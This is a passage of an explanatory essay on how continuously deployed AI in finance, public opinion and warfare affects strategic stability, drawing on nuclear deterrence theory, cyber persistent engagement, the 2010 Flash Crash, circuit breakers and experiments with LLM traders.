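# How AI in constant use in finance, public opinion and war affects strategic stability

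## What do strategic stability and continuous deployment mean?

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. American strategists developed the idea during the Cold War for nuclear weapons, which deter while they stay unused. Banks, media platforms and armed forces, by contrast, run artificial intelligence (AI) systems every day, and engineers change those systems while people rely on them. Continuous deployment means using and updating systems in this way, as opposed to holding a capability in reserve for a rare decision to use it. Strategists and AI researchers now argue, mostly in terms from the nuclear age, over whether continuous deployment makes confrontations between powers such as the United States and China more likely or harder to stop.

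### Stability in a crisis

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines strategic stability as a relationship in which states see no need to start or widen a war unless one of them decides that a threat to its core interests leaves it no other choice. Such a relationship can include considerable hostility and even war, but not a war that both sides wanted to avoid. The article acknowledges that stability is easier to define in the abstract than in a particular case.

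Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the pressure to attack first during a confrontation. In the 1950s American nuclear power rested largely on bombers, and a surprise attack could have caught many of them on their airfields. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, warned at the end of the decade that this made the balance delicate. In a bad enough crisis, even if neither side wanted a war, a Soviet leader had a reason to hit the airfields before the bombers took off, and an American leader had a reason to send the bombers before the airfields were hit. Missile submarines, which the US Navy began sending on patrol in 1960, eased the pressure because an attacker could not hope to find them all.

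The submarines gave the United States a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines mutually assured destruction as the situation in which each side recognises that both have this ability. It cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that the balance is stable only if neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

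Some invented figures show why this should restrain anyone. Suppose a leader rates the damage from an enemy first strike at 100 and the damage from no war at zero. The expected damage from waiting is then 100 times the probability that the enemy is about to attack. If the enemy's submarines would survive an attack, striking first might still lead to damage of 95, so it makes sense only if the leader is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. If a first strike could destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons and cut the damage to 20, it would make sense at any probability above 20%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's suspicion gives the other more reason to be suspicious.

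So mutual vulnerability gives leaders time. A leader who knows that the submarines will survive can wait and check whether an alarm is real. Horowitz and his co-authors write that the threat of mutual destruction led both superpowers to give pre-emption a smaller place in their war plans, and they quote Wohlstetter's remark that it offered "every inducement to both powers to reduce the chance of accidental war." *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, describes what followed 1945 as a de facto moratorium on nuclear use that no one at the time thought conceivable. It is hard to say how much of that record mutual vulnerability explains, and Horowitz and his co-authors write only that the peace "arguably relied in part" on it.

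AI might do harm by affecting either part of this calculation. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles would make striking first less dangerous for the attacker. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns that such tracking could erode a state's confidence in its power to retaliate. A hurried or corrupted picture of events would affect a leader's estimate of how likely an attack is.

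### Stability in peacetime

Arms race stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the pressure to build more or better arms in peacetime. By the late 1960s both superpowers were working on missiles that could shoot down other missiles. Such defenses in one country weaken the other's ability to retaliate, and the obvious response is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two defended sites, which removed one reason to build more warheads.

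The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, credits the negotiations of the 1970s and 1980s with stabilising the nuclear arms race. He says Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up with the United States. "Stabilising" overstates what happened in the 1970s, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing into the 1980s. By his count, the world now has about 12,300 warheads, and the number is rising again as China builds more.

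A step that improves crisis stability can weaken arms race stability. A country that doubles its submarine fleet becomes harder to disarm, which calms a crisis, but it also gives its rival a reason to build more weapons.

The security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, underlies most arms races. One state arms to protect itself. Its rival sees the weapons but cannot tell what they are intended for, so it arms in response. The first state then has more reason to be afraid than before, even though both states may have wanted only safety.

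A recent example is Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced in 2026. It is so good at finding software flaws that it discovered one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to more than 50 large organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to help secure their systems. But the same model can also find flaws in other people's systems, and Niall Ferguson argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, might reasonably suspect the United States of planning to act first and might consider moving before it does. Ferguson is inferring this. In the Chinese text he quotes, the head of state security, Chen Yixin, writes in much milder terms about preventing risks from frontier technologies and protecting strategic assets.

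*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. They do accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. The review also describes a model of technology races that combines the security dilemma with features of a patent race, in which nobody knows how far off the goal is and the first to reach it gains most.

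### How conflicts grow

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in scale or violence. Strategists classify it by what the people in charge meant to do.

Escalation is deliberate when leaders choose it knowingly. In January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to sink merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning in the waters around Britain. They expected this to bring the United States into the First World War but gambled on winning before American troops could make a difference.

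Inadvertent escalation happens when a state's deliberate action crosses a line that it did not know its rival had drawn. In October 1950, American-led forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea to destroy its army, and within weeks Chinese troops were fighting them. The example is imperfect because Beijing had sent a warning through the Indian ambassador, but Washington thought it was a bluff.

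Accidental escalation begins with an act that no leader ordered. Horowitz and colleagues list technical malfunction, human error and incomplete control over military forces among the causes. They know of no accidental war, so the examples are near misses. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this as the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly set off a nuclear war, though Oko did not use machine learning.

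The threat of retaliation can deter a leader from escalating deliberately, but it can't prevent a sensor from failing and does little to prevent misunderstandings about where the red lines are. Much of the worry about AI is therefore about accidental and inadvertent escalation.

### Developing, deploying and updating

To develop an AI model, engineers run very large amounts of data through a program that adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The result is a file that can make alarming things possible, but it has little effect outside the laboratory until somebody connects it to other systems.

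Deploying an AI system means connecting it to, for example, customers, a trading account or a feed of drone video. Updating it means changing it once it is already in use. Engineers may swap in a newer model, retrain the old one on fresh data, rewrite its standing instructions or give it access to new tools. A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on vast amounts of text that can converse, reason and act through software. An update may give an LLM a new ability overnight, and an outsider may see no sign of it.

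Updating in this sense includes changes that people make to a system. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any true self-learning AI system in service. In wartime, people make these changes fast. Charles Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that drone and software makers in Ukraine work directly with front-line units, and that product cycles now run to weeks. Niall Ferguson describes a plan by Shyam Sankar, of the software company Palantir, under which the American military would field new models within 30 days of their public release. Such schedules reduce the time for testing and leave a rival unsure which version of a system it is facing.

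AI is already used in the three fields where its effect on stability is disputed. Trading firms use algorithms to buy and sell securities in fractions of a second. Social media platforms use ranking algorithms to select much of what people see, and people ask LLMs questions about the news. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven system with Anthropic's Claude model to analyse data for operations that, according to the Pentagon, struck more than 2,000 targets in four days.

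### The claim, and who disputes it

The claim that continuous deployment weakens strategic stability has three parts, and one can accept any of them without the others.

1. Constant use removes the line between peace and use. A nuclear launch is a separate act that everyone can recognise. An AI system in daily service may never present such a moment.
2. Constant use speeds up crises and connects them. Trouble in a market, a false story or a clash at sea could spread into other fields before leaders have worked out what happened.
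3. The AI race has no pause points. A pause point is a moment in a competition at which stopping is visible to rivals and cheap enough to agree on.

The claim has several parts, and different writers argue for different ones. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, supports a version of the first part, comparing AI to the slow and uncertain cascades of a nuclear winter rather than to a sudden blast. Moratto (2026), in the opinion article *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, argues that a balance of power will not make the contest level off.

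The idea that AI speeds up crises has the most support. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present-day systems could accelerate escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links the danger to the race, which would hasten the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises James Johnson's argument that opaque machine reasoning could also disrupt the careful signalling that rivals depend on. Shanahan warns that an error in one AI system could spread to others linked to it, and that an adversary could use fabricated video of leaders to sway public opinion in a crisis.

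Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, comes closest to arguing that there are no pause points, observing that in a rivalry over innovation no advantage lasts long because others copy it or improve on it. Charles Ferguson thinks reliable checks on any AI arms treaty are nearly impossible, since states can hide or falsify software and training data. Niall Ferguson sees financial and physical limits as the only constraints on the race today, but believes Washington and Beijing could negotiate a way out.

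Skeptics have different reasons for doubt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* accepts that AI could raise nuclear risk, but expects the outcome to depend mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack and retaliate has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. The paper adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that there is too little evidence about AI in nuclear forces to reach a conclusion. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* emphasizes the role of politicians, who will still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) mocks war at machine speed as a prospect that is always ten years away, though its author, Jon Lindsay, wrote it before the Iran campaign.

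Other writers object to the nuclear comparison itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that it is misdirecting AI policy. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that it inflates expectations of AI and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Horowitz had warned in 2019, with Scharre and Velez-Green, that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation, but they also held that automation, properly used, could give leaders more time in a crisis.

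## How does AI in constant use differ from a stockpiled weapon?

A state builds a stockpiled weapon and keeps it in reserve, so using it is a separate and visible act. Nuclear warheads are the main example. AI in constant use differs from warheads in what rivals can see of each other, what they can signal in a crisis and what they lose if they stop using it.

### What rivals can see and signal

A nuclear attack has an unmistakable beginning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and radar then tracks its flight. Deterrence needs this clarity, because a threat to retaliate against an act works only when both sides can recognise the act. The use of AI is seldom so easy to recognise. AI helped with American planning in the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks, but the Iranians under attack saw aircraft and missiles, much as they would have without it. It would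 be hard for a government to draw a red line at such use, or for a rival to prove that it had held back.

One advantage of constant use is that people learn from it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that no large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists, so engineers would have to train a program to detect them on simulations. Software in daily use, by contrast, usually fails in small ways first. According to the same article, people typically trust a new tool too much, then too little, and ideally end up trusting it about as much as it deserves.

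Rivals can count warheads, or at least the missiles that carry them. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. No comparable figure exists for AI. Anyone who has a model can copy it, and tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes. Each side in a dispute may then think it is stronger. That is dangerous because two governments that both expect to win a war may have no reason to settle.

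Other countries might not detect even a very large advance in AI. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, aircraft carrying paper filters collected the radioactive debris. Iskander Rehman, in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?* (2025), written for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that any equivalent of those filters will exist when a country first builds an AI that surpasses people in every field. That uncertainty could drive states to arm and spy more aggressively, but Rehman does not think it must lead to war, because a leader who can't tell what the other side has may hesitate to attack first.

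Commanders can signal with nuclear forces without firing them, by raising or lowering their readiness. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Strategic Air Command moved to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for nuclear war. Its commander, General Thomas Power, addressed his forces over an uncoded radio channel that the Soviets could hear.

A system that already runs day and night has no higher level of readiness to move to. An officer could change its settings to let it act without human approval, but a rival would probably learn of this only from the results. Putting a stockpiled weapon on alert also takes time, which can help. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, one panellist argues that delay in responding can itself calm a crisis.

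### Change, dependence and the cost of stopping

The W76 warhead, which American submarines carry, entered service in 1978. Engineers have refurbished it since, but it deters in the same way as before. Horowitz and Kahn describe the value of nuclear weapons as binary, meaning that even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position. AI's value rises with its performance, so a lead in AI is valuable only while it lasts. A government that expects to lose its lead may be tempted to use its advantage early.

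Civilian life depends very little on nuclear warheads. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to Horowitz and Kahn, and a country can produce it without making bombs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, explain that power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, which gives inspectors a fairly clear line between civilian and military use. AI has no such line, because a system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a data centre that serves an army may also serve banks and hospitals. A general might therefore cause inadvertent escalation by ordering a strike that he thinks is limited to military computing but that the other side sees as an attack on its whole economy. Shared dependence could also make leaders more careful, but only if they know which services depend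 on which systems.

A stockpiled weapon is easier to stand down than AI in constant use. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, and little more than a week later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced matching steps, all without changing anyone's daily life. By contrast, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning to sort satellite images because there are now far too many for people to examine unaided, as Austin Long of MIT writes in the Federation of American Scientists report. If the agency switched the software off, it could not simply go back to doing the work by hand. A stand-down this disruptive makes a poor goodwill gesture, especially when the other side would struggle to confirm it.

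### A one-in-a-million error, 10,000 times a day

Constant use also lets small risks add up. Suppose that each automated decision has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error, and that a system makes 10,000 decisions a day. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of an error in a single decision. This comes to about 1% for one day and about 97% for a year, when n is 3.65 million.

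The result depends heavily on whether anyone catches the errors and whether they come together.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one uncaught error in a year | What a bad year looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checks | 97% | A few errors, spread out |
| Independent errors, 90% caught | 31% | Usually one error |
| Independent errors, 99% caught | 3.6% | Usually one error |
| Errors in batches of 100, no checks | 3.6% | 100 errors at once |

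The last two rows have the same probability but are not equally safe. Programs that share a model or a source of data may all fail on the same day. If the average number of errors stays the same, bunching them makes bad years rarer but much worse. A hundred simultaneous failures could look like an attack and overwhelm the people who must catch them.

Correlation also weakens the checks. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors together miss only 1% if their lapses are independent, which lowers the annual risk to 3.6%. If they always overlook the same errors, they miss 10% and the annual risk is 31%. A second reviewer who relies on the same software as the first may therefore add little protection.

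In practice nobody knows p, the probability that a decision is a dangerous error, and updates make it harder to find out. To be 95% confident that p is no higher than one in a million, testers need about three million decisions in a row without a dangerous error, which takes 300 days at 10,000 decisions a day. If engineers replace the model every 30 days, each version makes only 300,000 decisions. A perfect record then shows only that p is probably below one in 100,000, so dangerous errors could still average 36 a year. Engineers can use the old version's record as evidence if they can show that the new version behaves like it, but that takes testing too.

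### Nuclear forces also run all day

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear forces, because the system around the warheads is always running, even when the warheads are idle. Submarines are always on patrol, missile crews are always on duty, and computers constantly monitor for launches. According to Rehman, the American command network has more than 250 systems on land, under the sea, in the air and in space. Like any busy system, it makes mistakes. In November 1979 a training exercise made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms.

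Bombers are the clearest case of accumulated nuclear risk. From 1961 the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times to guard against a surprise attack. In 1966 one of them collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. In 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland with four more on board. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, and after the second the Air Force ended the flights. It could do so because missiles in silos and submarines already guaranteed retaliation. A bank or an army that runs on AI may have no similar substitute that can sit unused until it is needed.

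Some military AI is more like a stockpile. Armed forces have long kept certain radar and jamming settings secret until wartime so that enemies cannot prepare for them, and they have the same reason to hold back software. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The contrast is therefore between systems that act all the time and systems that wait, and both groups include nuclear and AI systems. Nuclear early warning runs constantly, but rivals can still count the missiles it supports, and the economy does not depend on it.

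### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Many people compare AI to nuclear weapons despite these differences. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 scholarly works that make the comparison. The works cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI does not resemble a nuclear weapon.

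Writers on AI borrow terms from nuclear theory. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any country from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Writers also draw warnings from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works in the review concludes that rivals will likewise see AI proposals as unfair if they lock in one country's lead. Hatz adds that the plan is still useful to people who want to propose something equally ambitious, because governments once took such ideas seriously.

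This defence of the analogy is reasonable, but its standard is rather easy to meet, because Hatz counts the comparison as instructive whether or not a nuclear policy would work for AI. Hatz also selected works that set out to draw insights from nuclear history, so most of their authors were likely to find some.

The main objections are to copying nuclear institutions for AI. Critics in Hatz's review stress that AI is intangible, fast-changing software, that private companies lead its development, and that governments don't agree on its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Horowitz and Kahn compare the nuclear non-proliferation system to an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient that nobody else can get. Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent,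 but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, and better algorithms can reduce the need for them.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points out in the Federation of American Scientists report that inspectors have a standard for how much plutonium or enriched uranium is significant for a weapon. It is much harder, Panda argues, to say how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because data and training methods also matter. Panda also suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may spread more as electricity and aviation did.

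These are good reasons to doubt that inspectors could treat chips like uranium. They are much weaker objections to the idea of crisis stability, which can apply to any technology that frightens governments. Rehman thinks nuclear strategy deals more richly with mutual vulnerability and escalation than any other body of strategic thought, provided people use it with discernment.

### Cyber operations as a closer precedent

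Klyman and Piliero suggest also looking at other fields, including cyberspace. States probe each other's networks every day. Outsiders can't count the tools they use, which lose their value as defenders repair flaws. Soldiers and civilians also depend on much of the same infrastructure. Cyber operations show what happens when rivals are in constant contact, though the comparison is inexact because a bank's trading program, unlike a hacker, has no victim in mind.

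Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, of the University of Cincinnati, set out a theory of this difference in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Harknett explained in a C4ISRNET interview, *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but in cyberspace something is always happening. Their alternative, persistent engagement, means working against hostile hackers continuously and as near to the source as possible, instead of waiting for an attack and threatening to punish it. US Cyber Command adopted the approach in 2018.

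Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) conclude in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* that fears of an uncontrollable spiral of cyber attacks are not warranted. They argue that rivals in cyberspace have settled into an "agreed competition" in which they keep the harm they cause below the level of an armed attack. The argument draws on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who noted that enemies in a limited fight often come to observe the same limits without ever stating them. Below the limit, a state may steal aircraft designs or interfere in an election. It has reason not to go further, because a cyber war would probably be long, expensive and indecisive, and an armed attack would entitle the victim to reply with conventional weapons in self-defence.

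Booth and Reddie (2026) observe in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence, because nothing happens. Constant contact leaves plenty of evidence, but experts disagree about what it shows.

Supporters of persistent engagement stress that the feared wars have not happened. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* makes this argument. Chatham House, a British research institute, also found no evidence that the strategy had contributed to significant instability, though it reported criticism that the strategy was very risky. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, reply that eight years of the strategy have brought no obvious fall in attacks and that the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. They also doubt that the theory explains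 the lack of war. Great powers have recently avoided most direct armed attacks of any kind on each other, so restraint in cyberspace may reflect a wider calm that is now fading.

Healey and Snyder expect counterattacks to make matters worse because each side thinks its own moves are fair and the other's are cheating. They cite an American intelligence assessment that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. His interference then provoked American outrage and a tougher response.

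The dispute is partly over what counts as "escalation". In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) examined 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 and classed 33 as escalatory, 15 as conflict without escalation and six as ineligible. They considered each campaign's practical impact, its links to a state, its connection to a crisis and whether it was sustained. A campaign can meet their test for escalation without coming anywhere near war. Fischerkeller and Harknett would count much of the same activity as normal competition. Constant contact may therefore have made cyber conflict more serious while staying below the level of war.

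The effects in a crisis are less certain. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In quieter times, these operations can ease tensions because they are temporary, covert and do not cause casualties. When war already seems likely, each side is tempted to use them early because they work best as a surprise. This is close to the problem of the bombers on their airfields in the 1950s. Fischerkeller himself, in a discussion for the Atlantic Council, warned against basing policy for crises and wars on assumptions from day-to-day competition.

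## What happens when AI systems trade without a break?

Financial markets have a longer record of machines in constant contact than cyberspace does. The record is also better, because exchanges log every order and regulators can read the logs afterwards. By 2010 computers did much of the trading in American shares and futures. On 6 May that year they drove prices down and most of the way back up in little more than half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. The crash did not require AI in the modern sense, since the program at the centre of the official account followed one fixed rule.

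### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' report at length and also analyzes every trade in E-mini futures, the market where the crash began. An E-mini contract amounts to a bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and one was then worth about $50,000.

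At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order.

The rule's weakness is that trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They soon began selling what they had bought, mostly to one another, which the investigators compared to a game of hot potato. In one 14-second stretch, by the regulators' count, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but ended up holding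 only about 200 more than before.

Trades between fast traders counted as volume, so the program sold faster. If outside buyers take 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though outside buyers want no more than before. Meanwhile, other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

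The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It activates when a chain of waiting orders is about to push the price more than six index points. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new opening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

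The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with bringing buyers back and restoring balance across the whole market. CME Group had an interest in making that claim, though the timing supports it. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, let alone agree on a response. The pause more likely helped because buy orders could accumulate instead of being used up one at a time by heavy selling.

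It did not stop individual shares from collapsing. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary savers, were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Falling prices had triggered standing orders to sell, and for some shares the only remaining offers to buy were one-cent placeholders that no one had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

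Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash, second by second, with the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price movements much as they had before, although slower market makers changed their behaviour. These middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, too few to absorb the 75,000 that one customer wanted to sell. Testing each high-frequency trader's software on its own would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

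### Circuit breakers and what gets past them

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices cross a set limit. American exchanges already had market-wide halts in 2010, but these required a fall of at least 10% and were not triggered. The present thresholds are lower, and individual shares have separate limits. The SEC describes both in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, and the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the hours when the market-wide halts apply. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) covers limits for trading at night.

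| Rule | What sets it off | What it does | Hours (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | Stops share trading for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | Stops share trading for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Ends trading for the day | Any time in the trading day |
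| Single-share bands | A share stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average price | Pauses that share for five minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. |
| Overnight bands | An order more than 20% beyond the evening's reference prices | Blocks the trade, with no automatic pause | 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. |

These rules suit a crash like the one in 2010, in which prices fall for no lasting reason and buyers return once they have time to look. They help much less when prices fall because of bad news. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% halt stopped American trading on four days in less than two weeks, and prices kept falling. Hui Chen, a finance professor, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether such frequent pauses were necessary during a shock to the real economy.

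A slow fall may not trigger the halts. If the index dropped 6% a day for five days, it would lose about 27% without setting off a market-wide halt. The rules also cover only the exchanges that adopt them, and currencies, government bonds and cryptocurrencies trade largely elsewhere.

A trading halt can speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who expect a halt try to sell before it starts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect", in which prices swing more violently as they near the limit that triggers a halt, and so become more likely to reach it. The paper also presents market data that support the model.

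China had an especially bad experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index moved 5% and a full closure at 7%. Because the limits were so close together, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the market closed. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days and lost more than a tenth of its value, and the authorities suspended the scheme. Shares might have fallen that week anyway, since investors were already worried about the Chinese economy, so the episode is consistent with the magnet effect but doesn't prove it. The same incentive to sell early would apply to a trading program that accounts for the limits, and it could act sooner than a person.

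Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and others were due to begin overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of total trading in the second quarter of the year. When so little is traded, a modest order can move prices a long way. The exchange that lists a share may halt trading in it at its own discretion, and the halt then lasts until the night session ends.

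In winter, those hours in New York are 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Beijing and Taipei. News of a clash in the Taiwan Strait could therefore affect American share prices when the fewest buyers are present and the automatic protection is weakest.

### Experiments with AI traders

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written out in full. An LLM trader reads news and prices and works out a response, so researchers have to observe how it behaves. Most have done so in small artificial markets.

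Investors copy each other, and this has long caused trouble. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLMs do it too. They repeated an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. In the experiment, traders take turns to buy or sell an asset whose true value they don't know. Each gets a private hint, in the form of a colour, that is right more often than not. Each also sees what earlier traders did, and can follow the hint or the crowd.

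The LLMs followed their own hint in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored it to act on other people's trades in 0–9% of cases, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they did so they tended to bet against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of LLM advice could mean fewer bubbles. They cite a similar finding by Henning and colleagues (2025), whose LLM traders kept an asset's price close to its fundamental value (the value of the income it would produce).

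Some of this independence was a mistake, because earlier trades contain information and a trader who ignores them gives up profit. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the best decision, the LLMs sometimes set aside their own hint, though they still tended not to join a herd. A bank would probably give its software similar guidance, so the first results may understate how much banks' systems would herd.

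In another variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of the usual meaning, and the LLMs then made very few rational choices. This might confuse a human trader too, but if thousands of accounts use the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once. The four models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may no longer have this problem but may have others.

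A run on a fund is a harder test, because the right choice depends on what everyone else will do. When many investors in a mutual fund ask for their money back, the fund must sell assets quickly at poor prices, and those who stay bear the loss. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts AI investors in this position. Everyone should leave if the fund's assets are bad enough and stay if they are good enough. In between, either choice makes sense as long as the other investors make it too.

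Anand and colleagues compared LLMs with Q-learning programs, which score each possible action, update the scores after every round and mostly choose the action with the highest score. The Q-learners coordinated well until the fund carried a small risk of default. They then withdrew their money far too often, even when staying in would have paid better.

The reason is what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Suppose that leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, when there is a default. Staying pays 1.08 on average. Suppose also that a program has correctly scored staying at 1.08 and gives each new result a weight of one-fifth. A single default cuts that score to 0.86, below the 1 from leaving, so the program leaves. If it rarely tries staying again,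 it may take a very long time to discover that staying is better.

The LLMs avoided this error because they reasoned about average returns instead of learning from each loss. In the middle range, however, models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left, some stayed, and the outcome was hard to foresee. In line with theory, they became more consistent when each received slightly different private information about the fund. An investor who receives bad news about the fund has reason to think others have too, so they all have a similar point at which to leave.

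A regulator who knew that a market ran on Q-learners could at least guess how it would fail, but this would be much harder with LLMs in the middle range.

### When models think alike

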